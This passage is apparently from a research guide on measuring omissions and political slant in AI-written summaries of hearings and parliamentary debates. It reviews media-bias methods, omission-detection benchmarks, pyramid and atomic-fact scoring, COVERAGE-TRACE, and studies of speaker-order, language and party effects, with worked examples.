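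Another likely reason is that the system doesn't record which side a missing statement would have helped. An outlet that dropped both sides' important points equally would score as badly as one that dropped only the left's. The count therefore measures incompleteness rather than slant. This would be much easier to fix for a hearing, because the transcript shows who made each point.

Liu and colleagues did take sides into account, by comparing left-leaning and right-leaning outlets' articles on the same story. Software first broke each article into events (roughly, who did what to whom). For example, when President Biden pushed for gun legislation after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the Washington Post included a survivor's plea for safer schools, while the New York Post reported that fact-checkers had rejected a claim Biden made about the Second Amendment.

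One study first tested whether an outlet's choice of events reveals its political leaning. A model given only one article at a time predicted the outlet's leaning with an F1 score of 64%. The score rose to 88% when the model could compare articles on the same story.

Comparing articles across outlets worked well for predicting which way an article leaned, but finding the events responsible for the lean was much harder. Annotators marked 828 partisan events in 50 articles about the Texas shooting and the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. At least 95% of each side's partisan events appeared only in that side's articles. The best model identified the marked events with an F1 of 34%, compared with 29% for random guessing. Its mistakes included choosing a story's main event, which both sides had to report, and missing implied criticism.

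Pooling also can't reveal a fact that every outlet ignored, or show which outlet made the worse choice when two differ. An auditor who compared several language models' summaries of a hearing without checking the transcript would have the same problems. Models with similar training might well omit the same things.

### Borrowed party language

Another method, which takes much less work, uses the phrases that politicians favour. Gentzkow and Shapiro's 2010 slant index, as Nakov and colleagues describe it, starts with phrases that members of Congress from one party used more often than those from the other in 2005. Republicans preferred "death tax" and "war on terror", while Democrats preferred "estate tax" and "war in Iraq". Gentzkow and Shapiro then measured how often each of 433 newspapers used these phrases.

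This method mostly misses omissions. A newspaper that never mentions the tax uses neither name for it, so there is nothing to count. If a summary of the rent-cap hearing gave all eight arguments for the cap in neutral language and none against it, a phrase count might show no slant. It would detect the omission only if the opponents' arguments had included distinctive slogans.

Phrase counts can also make an accurate summary look slanted. If a Republican senator says "death tax" and the summary quotes the senator accurately, the phrase counts as Republican language, just as it would if the summariser had chosen the phrase itself.

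### What selective coverage does to an audience

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested the effects of partisan news in 2020 by paying regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN. They told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN. The sample was roughly 800 people, 92% of them Republicans, according to CJR (2022), a journalism review. Broockman and Kalla randomly assigned more than 300 of them to earn $15 an hour for watching CNN over four weeks, and paid only those who correctly answered quizzes on the programmes. The control group was not paid to watch.

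CNN gave much more attention to Covid-19 and election integrity, while Fox concentrated on race and protests. In follow-up surveys, the people paid to watch CNN were 6 percentage points more likely than the control group to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States. They were also 7 points more likely to support voting by mail and 6 points less likely to believe that Biden would defund the police, according to Yale Alumni Magazine.

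The viewers' feelings towards Donald Trump cooled slightly, but Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how they voted. Most went back to Fox, and many of the effects seem to have faded. *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* summarizes the version published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025. It stresses that the viewers learned from CNN and moderated their views, although theories of motivated reasoning predict that unwelcome information can backfire.

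Broockman and Kalla attribute part of the change to *partisan coverage filtering*, in which a network chooses what to report based on whether it helps its own side. Fox was far less likely than CNN to report Trump's failures on Covid-19, and CNN was far less likely than Fox to report his success in getting Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain to normalise relations. As this explanation predicts, the viewers who switched learned more of what CNN emphasised and less of what Fox emphasised. They also became more doubtful that Fox would discuss something bad Trump had done.

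The experiment is good evidence that a different selection of news can change what people know and believe, even people with strong political loyalties. It can't separate the effect of omission from the effects of other differences between the channels, such as tone and presenters. To test omission alone, researchers would give people two versions of a summary that differed only in what they left out.

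### What a transcript changes

In 1973 Stevenson and colleagues defined media bias as imbalance in coverage rather than departure from the truth. According to Nakov and colleagues, Stevenson's team noted that researchers can measure departure from the truth only with an accurate record of the event, such as a trial transcript.

Anyone auditing summaries of hearings or debates usually has a full transcript, which contains everything the summary could have included. They therefore don't need to pool rival accounts or look for a substitute. The transcript also shows who said what, so auditors can usually tell which side an omitted point belonged to. The summariser is not responsible for any imbalance in the witnesses the committee invited.

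The gatekeeping problem then becomes a dispute about which arguments matter most. The rent-cap summary had room for eight arguments out of twenty, so an opponent who complains about a missing one has to show that it mattered more than one the summary kept. In *Perceptions of newsworthiness are contaminated by a political usefulness bias*, Pashler and Heriot found that people's judgements of what is newsworthy depend partly on what is useful to their politics. They warn that familiar safeguards, such as asking both sides for comment, do nothing about bias in deciding which stories deserve coverage.

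In the Austrian study, readers' party preferences made the most difference to whether newspapers reported press releases with high news value, and almost none for the least newsworthy releases. If AI summaries follow the same pattern, auditors should pay particular attention to the few most important arguments, because giving every omitted argument equal weight could hide a slant in them.

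## How can a missing fact or argument be detected?

Omissions are harder to check than invented claims because they leave no sentence in the summary to inspect. A reader has to go through the transcript and decide, for each of perhaps several hundred statements, whether it mattered and whether the summary conveys it, even if in different words.

Language models are also worse at finding missing text than added text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy that lacked about a tenth of its lines, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The models had both versions, so they did not have to judge importance or meaning. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71%, and no model scored above 40% on code. Three of the models also received documents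 with extra lines from Harry Potter. They found nearly all of these lines in the poems and scored at least 86% on code.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of text to other pieces. Attention can't relate text to a line that isn't there. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when the researchers put a placeholder where each missing line had been, which fits this explanation. Placeholders can't help with checking a real summary, because nobody knows in advance where the gaps are.

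Newer models do much better on the easier documents. In a rerun reported in *Croissant Tasks* (2026), Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences, but 23% or 45% on code, depending on how the researchers rebuilt the test. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried the task with contracts, code and maths problems in *The Text Uncanny Valley*. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku all did markedly worse when stray spaces broke up many of the words. Text from scanned documents often has such spaces, so auditors should clean scanned transcripts before using them.

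Listing missing lines is still far easier than auditing a summary, which rewords nearly everything it keeps.

### Word overlap and embeddings

The oldest automatic scores compare whole texts. ROUGE counts the words, or short runs of words, that a summary shares with another text. If a witness at the rent-cap hearing said "landlords will sell" and the summary reads "owners may leave the market", the two phrases share no words, so the argument adds nothing to the ROUGE score even though the summary includes it.

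BERTScore handles rewording better because it compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each word in its context. But almost any summary of the hearing will be about rents, landlords and tenants, so it will resemble the transcript whichever arguments it leaves out. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, scored summaries of the same European Parliament debate by Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku. Both got a BERTScore of 0.84, although Haiku's summary made the proposals look far less contested than they had been.

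Neither score identifies what is missing. For that, an auditor needs a list of things the summary could have conveyed.

### The pyramid method

In *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007), annotators list the *content units* in several people's summaries of the same material. A content unit is a piece of meaning no longer than a clause, and its weight is the number of summaries that contain it. In one example, all six summaries of an industrial espionage case reported that a manager called Lopez had left General Motors for Volkswagen, so that unit had a weight of six. Only three gave the date, March 1993, so the date had a weight of three. Different wordings could count as the same unit, as with "he left GM for VW" and "recruitment of GM's" Lopez.

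Few units appear in every summary and many appear in only one, which gives the pyramid its shape. The score for a new summary is

score = total weight of its units / highest total possible with the same number of units

Suppose four people summarise a hearing on a rent cap, and their summaries contain five arguments between them.

| Argument | Side | Weight | In the AI summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
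| Tenants face sudden rent rises | for | 4 | yes |
| Nurses and teachers are moving away | for | 3 | yes |
| Developers will stop building | against | 3 | no |
| Landlords will sell | against | 2 | no |
| Nearby towns already have caps | for | 1 | yes |

The AI summary's three arguments weigh 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. The best three would have weighed 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, so the summary scores 0.8 even though it contains nothing from the cap's opponents. An auditor measuring slant has to total the weights for each side separately, which here gives supporters 8 out of 8 and opponents 0 out of 5.

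The original score also overrates short summaries. A summary that conveyed only the first argument would score 4 out of 4. Nenkova and colleagues therefore defined a modified score, which uses the average number of units in the human summaries. That average is about three in the example, so the one-argument summary would score 4 out of 10. In a 2005 evaluation of summarisation systems, the modified score distinguished better between systems and agreed more closely with other human ratings.

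The weights assume that the human writers are equally good at choosing what matters, but on a political topic equally good writers may still choose differently. If three of the four writers favoured the cap, their shared preferences could push its supporters' arguments to the top of the pyramid. Recruiting the same number of writers from each side would reduce this problem. Commissioning four human summaries of every committee meeting would still be too expensive, but the method is practical for a sample of meetings.

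### Atomic facts

A cheaper approach takes the list from the transcript itself. A person or a language model splits the transcript into atomic facts, short statements that each make one checkable claim, and decides whether the summary conveys each of them. Each fact also gets a weight for its salience. The summary's *recall* is then

recall = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the salience of fact i, and cᵢ is 1 if the summary conveys it and 0 if not.

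The weights can change the result greatly. The summary in the original rent-cap example conveyed four of the opponents' twelve arguments, an unweighted recall of 33%. Suppose four of the twelve were major arguments with a weight of 3 and the other eight were minor ones with a weight of 1, for a total weight of 20. The opponents' weighted recall would be 60% (12/20) if the summary conveyed the four major arguments, but 20% (4/20) if it conveyed four minor ones.

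*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) compares three automated ways to measure the share of relevant facts in a set of background texts that an answer conveys. The study used answers to questions rather than summaries.

The most elaborate method relies on entailment. A language model splits the answer and the background texts into atomic facts, rewrites each to make sense alone, and discards those that are barely relevant to the question. It then compares the facts in pairs, and a background fact counts as conveyed if something in the answer implies it. With R facts in the answer and C in the background texts, this takes 2RC + C(C − 1) comparisons, or 269,500 for a 20-fact summary of a 500-fact hearing.

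The simplest method is to give a model all the material at once and ask it to list the facts that the summary covers and those it misses. Another is to have the model write questions about the texts, answer them separately from each text, and compare the answers.

When the researchers checked 50 outputs by hand, the simplest method's lists were fully correct in 88% of cases, against 66% for the question method and 48% for entailment. Entailment probably did worse because it compared facts without their context. But the simple method's accuracy depended more on which model ran it. With one model, it sometimes failed to match a fact in a long text to the same fact worded differently. Hearing transcripts are long and speakers repeat each other in different words, so the question method may be safer for them.

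Recall figures from different methods are not comparable. When Dejl and colleagues scored one model's answers to 500 questions from a Reddit forum, average recall was 83% with the simple method and 71% with the question method, probably because the questions covered finer details. An auditor comparing two parties has to use the same method and facts of the same size for both.

Models detect omissions much better when they check a summary against a list of facts from the source than when they give an overall verdict. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed single facts from notes of medical consultations. Judge models that scored each note as a whole did little better than chance at ranking the incomplete note below the intact one. They improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each in the note. A single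 prompt that required both steps flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the complete notes.

That is still a poor detection rate, and much worse than the 88% in Dejl and colleagues' check would suggest, but the tasks differed. Many of Dejl and colleagues' answers reflected only some of the background texts, so they lacked a lot of material, while Fox and colleagues removed one fact from an otherwise complete note. A summary that drops most of one party's case should be easier to catch than one that drops a single point.

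Salience is hard to grade consistently. In Fox and colleagues' study, two models that graded the importance of the same medical details without written guidance agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.18). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, though for a different pair of models and a different set of details. A council could write a similar rubric for hearings, but both sides would have to accept it before anyone knew which arguments it favoured.

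### COVERAGE-TRACE: change the source and watch the summary

All these methods require a person or a model to read the summary and decide whether it conveys a fact. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) instead changes one fact in the source, keeps the summary fixed, and measures how much less likely the summary becomes.

In one meeting transcript, a speaker said that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well. One summary repeated "nearly three quarters", and another had only "a large share". The researchers changed the figure in the transcript to two thirds, one half and one third in turn. Each change should make the precise summary much less likely but affect the vague one less, because it doesn't depend on the exact figure.

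The calculation uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word or part of a word, known as a token. The model doesn't write anything. It reads the transcript and then the finished summary, and at each step the researchers record the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For a summary S of T tokens and a source X, the average log-likelihood is

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × Σₜ log p(sₜ | X, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

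where sₜ is token number t. If X′ is the source with one fact changed, the drop in likelihood is

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

The researchers averaged Δ over up to three replacements for each fact. A large average drop suggests that the summary conveys the fact, so they put a minus sign in front of the average to make a higher score mean stronger evidence of omission.

Suppose a 20-token summary contains the word "quarters", and the change to the transcript cuts that word's probability from 60% to 6% while leaving the other tokens alone. The drop is log(10)/20, or about 0.115. Because the formula divides by length, the same change in a 300-token summary would produce a drop of only 0.008, which makes scores from summaries of different lengths hard to compare.

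Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries drawn from 68 meeting transcripts in the QMSum collection. The summaries in each pair were the same except that one conveyed a chosen fact and the other omitted it or made it vague. They reported *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen summary with an omission gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen summary without one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

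| Test | AUROC across four models |
|---|---|
| Several replacements, averaged | 0.764–0.825 |
| One replacement | 0.713–0.779 |
| Replacement taken from a different example | 0.533–0.553 |
| Deleting an unrelated passage | 0.493–0.527 |
| One replacement, corrected for paraphrase | 0.591–0.624 |

The best text-only alternative, an entailment model that checked whether the summary implied the fact, reached 0.640. The two control tests scored close to chance, so the signal comes from the chosen fact and not from changing the transcript in general.

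To correct for paraphrase, the researchers also reworded the fact without changing its meaning, measured how much that lowered the summary's likelihood, and subtracted the result. The corrected score was weaker than the competing text-only method's uncorrected score. In one case, replacing "simple" with "complex" in the source correctly distinguished the two summaries, but so much of the effect came from wording that replacing it with "straightforward" reversed their order. The comparison between methods is inexact because the corrected figures cover only 76 pairs and the text-only method's score was not corrected in the same way. Still, much of what COVERAGE-TRACE measures appears to be shared wording.

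This could mislead an audit of political summaries. If a summariser quotes ministers word for word but paraphrases the opposition, changes to ministers' statements will cause larger drops. The auditor would then report that the summaries cover the government better, even if they convey both sides' points equally well.

Debates raise other difficulties for the method. With one replacement, it did better on quantities (0.888) than on the reasons for decisions (0.719), and debates consist mostly of reasons. These subsets had only 20 and 24 pairs. The researchers also limited each source to 3,500 characters, roughly four minutes of speech. In a full hearing, five speakers may make the same argument, and if it is changed in only one speech, the summary could still draw on the other four.

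An automated check also found construction errors, such as leaving a second copy of the fact unchanged, in 12 of the benchmark's 80 pairs. Without those pairs, the AUROC for averaged replacements was 0.749–0.821, so the errors do not explain the main result.

An auditor can use COVERAGE-TRACE on summaries from any system, because the model that calculates the likelihoods does not have to be the one that wrote the summary. But someone must first choose which facts to test.

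### Learning salience from past summaries

Clinicians have summarised patients' hospital stays for decades, so hospitals have a lot of evidence about which facts matter. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used summaries from 5,000 admissions to train a model that predicts what a clinician would include.

To build OmitEHR, researchers first had GPT-5-mini compare every sentence in a patient's notes with the clinician's summary. It labelled 5.9% of the 2.9 million sentences as directly included, 30.5% as indirectly related and the rest as unrelated. They then trained a smaller model to predict whether a sentence would be included or related, based on the sentence and the surrounding notes. To check a new AI-written summary, OmitEHR ranks the sentences in the notes by predicted salience and keeps the top 100. A language model checks whether the summary covers each of these, and OmitEHR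 flags any that the summary leaves out.

Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked omissions for each of 25 AI-written summaries, without knowing which system had flagged them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary from OmitEHR, against 3.3 from a system that prompted GPT-5-mini to judge salience directly. Both clinicians confirmed an average of 2.8 and 0.7, respectively. Screening a summary took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents. The review shows that many of the flagged omissions were real, but nobody checked the full notes for omissions that OmitEHR missed.

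Parliaments and councils have archives of minutes and briefings that could serve the same purpose, but these past summaries may be slanted themselves. Suppose a council's minute-takers regularly recorded landlords' cost estimates and left out tenants' accounts of eviction. A model trained on those minutes would learn to rank such accounts low, and would not flag an AI summary that left them out. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their labels have the same limitations as the clinicians' summaries, which may miss important information.

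Professional summaries can have serious gaps even without a political motive. When Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinicians' notes against transcripts of the consultations, every note had at least one material discrepancy, and missing facts were the most common kind.

An auditor could check past minutes for slant by counting how often they included each side's statements. But a gap could reflect either the minute-takers' slant or a real difference in how much each side had to say. It might be better to train one model on summaries by government staff and another on summaries by opposition staff, and flag anything that either model ranks highly. Disagreements between the models would also show which arguments the sides value differently.

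### Do the reasons for and against a proposal survive?

A summary can include every fact in an argument but leave out the conclusion they were used to support. For example, it might report that landlords may sell and that the town is short of homes, but not that opponents gave these as reasons to reject the cap. Counting facts will not detect this omission.

Cunningham and colleagues address this by mapping a debate as a network. Each provision of the proposal under debate and each argument from a speech is a point in the network. Links show which arguments support or attack a provision or another argument. The researchers build one network from the transcript and another from the summary, then compare how well each provision fares in the two.

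Every provision starts with a strength of 0.5 and every speech argument with 0.2. Supporting arguments combine so that each extra one adds a little less: two with a strength of 0.2 give 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.36. Attacking arguments combine in the same way. A provision's final strength is then

strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × (combined support − combined opposition)

Suppose one argument supports a rent cap, two attack it, and no argument attacks any of those three. The cap's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.36) = 0.42, which indicates slight net opposition. If the summary drops both attacks, the strength rises to 0.6, and the cap appears to have had net support.

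The researchers tried this on European Parliament debates from between 2006 and 2008. They published results for two debates, each summarized by Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. These are the figures for the second debate.

| Measure | Debate | Sonnet's summary | Haiku's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments connected to a provision | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Average share of arguments in favour | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
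| Provisions with the same formal acceptability | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Provisions with the same balance (net support, net opposition or neither) | – | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Provisions with a strength within 0.1 of the original | – | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The perfect scores on formal acceptability, a stricter test from argumentation theory, mean little because no provision passed it in either the debate or the summaries. The other measures are more informative. Sonnet's summary almost matched the debate's average share of supporting arguments but misrepresented the balance on nearly half of the provisions, so an accurate average can hide errors on individual points.

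The errors also went in one direction for the seven provisions whose strengths Cunningham and colleagues reported, with every strength higher in both summaries than in the debate. One provision called on the European Commission and member states to continue the Better Regulation programme. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. The network for Haiku's summary had three arguments in favour of the provision and one against, while Sonnet's had five in favour and six against. If this happened across hundreds of debates, the summaries would be slanted towards whoever backs the proposals.

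Two debates are too few to establish that, and the measurements are rough. Claude Haiku also built the networks, and in a separate test it classified only 68% of links between arguments correctly. That partly reflects the difficulty of the task, since the human experts agreed with each other on 77%. Some of the links look doubtful. For example, one of the three arguments counted as supporting the Better Regulation provision was that isolation was not an option for the EU. In the scoring, a provision that nobody discussed keeps its starting strength of 0.5, the same as one on which the two sides were evenly matched. A summary that moves such an undiscussed provision to 0.52 is therefore counted as changing the balance.

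The method also doesn't match individual arguments in the debate to those in the summary, which the researchers leave for future work. It can show that the summary left out much of the opposition to a provision, but an auditor would still need a list of arguments from the transcript to find out which objections are missing and who made them.

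## Are some speakers and parties left out more than others?

In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) measured how well summaries by five language models conveyed each speaker in European Parliament debates. They found differences by speaking order, language and party. Argument networks, which the three developed with another researcher, do not measure this.

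The 50 debates date from 2005 and 2006 and contain 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from seven party groups, the alliances in which members of national parties sit. The researchers chose this period because the Parliament was still producing official English translations of the speeches. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5 from OpenAI, and two smaller models that anyone can download, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3. Each model summarised every debate in four ways from the multilingual transcript and four ways from the English one, for a total of 2,000 summaries.

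### Scoring one speaker at a time

To score a summary, the researchers gave it to a sixth model, Alibaba's Qwen3, without the transcript, and had it reconstruct a given speaker's contribution from what the summary attributed to that speaker. They then compared the reconstruction with the actual speech using BERTScore. If the summary conveys a speech well and makes clear who gave it, the two should be similar. If the summary ignores the speaker, Qwen3 has nothing to work from and the score is zero.

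They illustrate the method with three people discussing office spending. John strongly supports spending more money on doughnuts, Paul thinks that is a waste of money, and Ringo wants to spend the money on pastries. The table shows the scores of four summaries. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of consecutive words that two texts share.

| Summary | ROUGE-2, whole summary | BERTScore, whole summary | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
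|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions reversed | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

When the researchers scored each summary as a whole, the accurate paraphrase came last on both measures, because swapping two names leaves nearly all the words in place and dropping Ringo leaves about two thirds of them. Scoring each speaker separately ranks both defective summaries below the paraphrase. The summary without Ringo scores 0.51, which is two thirds of 0.77, as expected when one of three speakers scores zero.

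The paraphrase scores only slightly higher, though, and far below the faithful summary. Like COVERAGE-TRACE, the method still gives copied wording higher scores, so it can favour a party whose members the summary quotes over one whose members it paraphrases.

BERTScore combines two measures. *Recall* matches each word of the speech to the closest word in the reconstruction, so it falls when the summary leaves things out. *Precision* matches each word of the reconstruction to the closest word in the speech, so it falls when the summary attributes things to the speaker that the speech doesn't support. In *Bias in News Summarization*, Steen and Markert (2023) distinguished inclusion bias from hallucination bias for people mentioned in news articles. Cunningham and colleagues use recall and precision to apply this distinction to speakers. A gap between parties in recall suggests inclusion bias,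 and a gap in precision suggests hallucination bias.

When a summary omits a speaker, the reconstruction for that speaker is empty, and BERTScore software normally gives it zero for both recall and precision. The researchers changed the precision to 1, because a summary that attributes nothing to a speaker attributes nothing false. That is reasonable for one speaker but can distort a party's average. Suppose precision is 0.6 for every speaker who appears. A party whose speakers all appear averages 0.6, while a party with a quarter of its speakers left out averages 0.7, so the party omitted more often looks more accurately represented. It would be better to compare precision only among speakers who appear, and to report separately how many are left out.

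To check the reconstruction step, the researchers had four models reconstruct the same 147 speeches, and the correlation between any two models' scores was at least 0.74. Three experts also examined Qwen3's extractions for 30 speakers and rated them 96% accurate. Qwen3 therefore seems to report reliably what a summary attributes to a speaker. Neither check shows that a higher BERTScore means the summary kept more of the speaker's arguments. Testing that would require people to compare the summaries with the speeches.

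### Early, middle and late speakers

To measure the effect of speaking order, the researchers fitted a curve to the scores for each model. For a single method of summarising, the formula is

log(μ / (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

where μ is the expected score and x is the speech's place in the debate, from about 0 for the first to 1 for the last. The logarithm keeps predicted scores between 0 and 1, and the squared term allows the curve to dip in the middle. For Claude Sonnet 4 summarising in a single step, the published coefficients are −0.174, −4.410 and 3.311. For a speech halfway through, the right-hand side comes to −1.55, which means an expected score of 0.17.

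The same calculation gives the expected scores below for the first, middle and last speakers. The last two columns are for summaries written in stages.

| Model | Single step | One added stage | Two added stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.44, 0.20, 0.21 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.34, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.47, 0.49, 0.45 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
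| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.17, 0.08, 0.55 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.07, 0.28 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

When summarising in a single step, the Claude models strongly favoured early speakers, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late ones and left out many in the middle entirely. GPT-5 was the least affected by speaking order.

Early speeches may deserve more attention, because debates in the European Parliament usually open with the member who drafted the report under discussion, followed by speakers for the party groups. But all five models summarised the same debates, and GPT-5's curve is much flatter than Sonnet's, so the importance of the opening speeches is unlikely to explain most of Sonnet's gap.

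In a parliament where a minister opens every debate, an order effect like Sonnet's would slant the summaries towards the government, whichever party was in office.

### Asking for equal attention, and summarising in stages

The simplest remedy the researchers tried was to tell the model to "give equal attention to all speakers in your summary". This did not significantly change any model's order curve. It also lowered GPT-5's scores throughout the debate, from 0.42 to 0.28 for a middle speaker, perhaps because the model gave everyone a brief mention. The instruction probably failed because the model still had to find, compare and condense about 25 speeches at once, so the middle of the transcript was no easier to use.

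To summarise a debate in stages, the model first summarises each speech separately, so at this point one speech can't take space from another. Each speech summary has a headline, two or three quotations, and headings for the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and any proposals. With one added stage, the model then writes the debate summary from these speech summaries. With two, it first writes separate summaries of all the issues, all the positions, all the arguments and all the proposals, and then combines the four. For a debate with 25 speeches, adding two stages takes 30 requests to the model instead of one.

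Adding two stages flattened the curve for the four models with marked order effects. Adding only one did not always help. It left Phi-4's middle speakers at 0.08 while raising the last speaker from 0.19 to 0.55, and Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern. Cunningham and colleagues say that staging reduces the order effect in every model, but their coefficients for Phi-4 and Gemma 3 support this only for two added stages.

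The curve can also flatten because summaries convey early speakers less well. In Sonnet's summaries, adding two stages raised the middle speaker's score from 0.17 to 0.26 but lowered the first speaker's from 0.46 to 0.38. Gemma 3's curve became nearly level because the model conveyed every speaker poorly. GPT-5 conveyed middle speakers better in a single step than any of the other four models did with staging. Part of its advantage might come from longer summaries, so a fair comparison would give every model the same word limit.

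The researchers attribute the benefit to the headings, which they took from political science research on bargaining. According to their review, an earlier study found that staging helped with scientific papers, which have a standard structure, but hurt with other kinds of text. They did not try staging the same debates with different headings, so the benefit might instead come from handling each speech separately.

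### Order effects in other texts

Other studies have produced mixed results on how common order effects are. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites research in which some models favoured the beginning of a text and others the end, and the pattern changed as texts got longer. Researchers have found no order effect in short sets of news articles or in consultation responses.

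Researchers at Portland State University found that when tweets were arranged in blocks by dialect group, a model drew up to three times as much content from whichever group came first. This is a concern for hearings where all of one side's witnesses speak before the other's. Shuffling the tweets largely removed the effect, but shuffling a debate would separate replies from the speeches they answer.

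Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025), in *Not Lost After All*, argue that poor measurement explains much of the reported neglect of the middle. Earlier studies traced a summary's content to its source by shared pairs of words. On one set of news articles, only 50% of the source sentences this method picked were correct, against 78% for a model that reads the summary and source sentences together. The researchers also had five older models summarise two joined documents in both orders. The order significantly changed how many sentences the models used from a document in 13 of 15 comparisons, but always by less than one sentence. This is good evidence that order effects can be small, but a test with only two documents can't show what happens to speakers in the middle, such as the twelfth of 25.

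The closest material to parliamentary debates is in *PoSum-Bench*, a collection that includes 500 US city meetings averaging more than 10,000 words. Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues (2025) used it to measure whether summaries favoured the beginning or end of a conversation. For the ten small models in their main comparison, the average size of this bias fell from between 1.34 and 1.62 in short conversations to 0.03 in the longest. They warn that the models may have covered too little of the long texts for a preference to show. Their measure also shrinks with length, falling from 1.55 to 0.09 even for artificial summaries built entirely from the first 35% of each conversation. A low score for a long meeting is therefore only weak evidence that a summary favours neither the beginning nor the end.

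Larger and newer models are better at using information from anywhere in a text, at least when they have to find a single answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, varied the position of the document containing an answer among 20 documents. In English, accuracy varied by 6.8 percentage points for the smallest model and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. A summariser has to weigh many speeches instead of finding one fact, so this doesn't show that order effects have disappeared from summaries. But the five models in the European Parliament study date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well have smaller order effects.

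### Language

Speakers of less widely used languages also scored lower. Cunningham and colleagues used the number of Wikipedia articles in a language as a rough guide to how much of that language the models had seen in training. The language effect was smaller than the effect of speaking order, and staging did little to reduce it. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 showed no detectable language effect for speeches in the middle of a debate, because almost all speakers there scored so badly.

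The researchers expected the penalty to disappear when models worked from the official English translations, but it did not. They suggest that some information was lost when official translators worked through an intermediate language. A simpler explanation may be the scoring software, which compared what the English summary conveyed with each speech in its original language. The software may match English with Estonian less well than English with English, so even a perfect summary of an Estonian speech could score lower. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. Comparing the reconstructions with the official English translations would show how much of the penalty it causes.

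### Party

To compare parties, the researchers estimated how well each group's members would score for a speech in the middle of a debate. Both Claude models conveyed left-of-centre groups better than other groups, as did Phi-4, but only when it summarised in stages. The paper's abstract describes the party difference as common to all the models, but the detailed results show it for only these three. The researchers present the estimates as charts, which show the direction of the gap more clearly than its size.

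The left-of-centre groups' advantage was in recall, meaning the summaries included more of what their members said. This looks like inclusion bias. The evidence against hallucination bias is weaker, because the rule for speakers left out of a summary can make a neglected party's precision look high.

Phi-4's single-step summaries may have hidden its party gap at first because they left out so many speakers. Suppose a model keeps 60% of the left's points and 40% of the right's in the speeches it covers. If it covers one speech in ten, it conveys 6% of the left's points and 4% of the right's, a gap that is easy to miss. If it covers half the speeches, the figures are 30% and 20%. An audit may therefore find no slant in a poor summariser and detect it only once the summariser improves.

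But staging may also have created some of the gap. The notes have headings for arguments and proposals, which suit members who speak in that form. If left-of-centre members did so more often, staging would help them more. Comparing Phi-4's single-step and staged summaries for only the speakers who appear in both would help to tell these explanations apart.

Adjusting for speaking order hides any political advantage that comes from the order itself. If large groups speak first and a model's summaries favour early speakers, the summaries will also favour large groups. Auditors should report each party's unadjusted average as well as the adjusted one, since readers see summaries of debates as they happened.

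### What else could explain the party gap?

The formula for the party comparison accounts only for speaking order. Steen and Markert use a stricter definition of inclusion bias, in which group membership must affect who is included among people who are similarly salient in the source. To show bias by that definition, the researchers would have to rule out that left-of-centre speeches were easier to summarise or more important to the debates.

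Some parties may be covered less because their members give longer speeches. If a summary conveys two points from each speaker, it covers 67% of the points made by a member who made three, but 20% of those made by a member who made ten. If right-of-centre members gave longer speeches, a summariser that gave every speaker equal space would cover a smaller share of the right's points. Whether that counts as slant depends on whether the baseline is equal space for each speaker or an equal share of each speaker's points.

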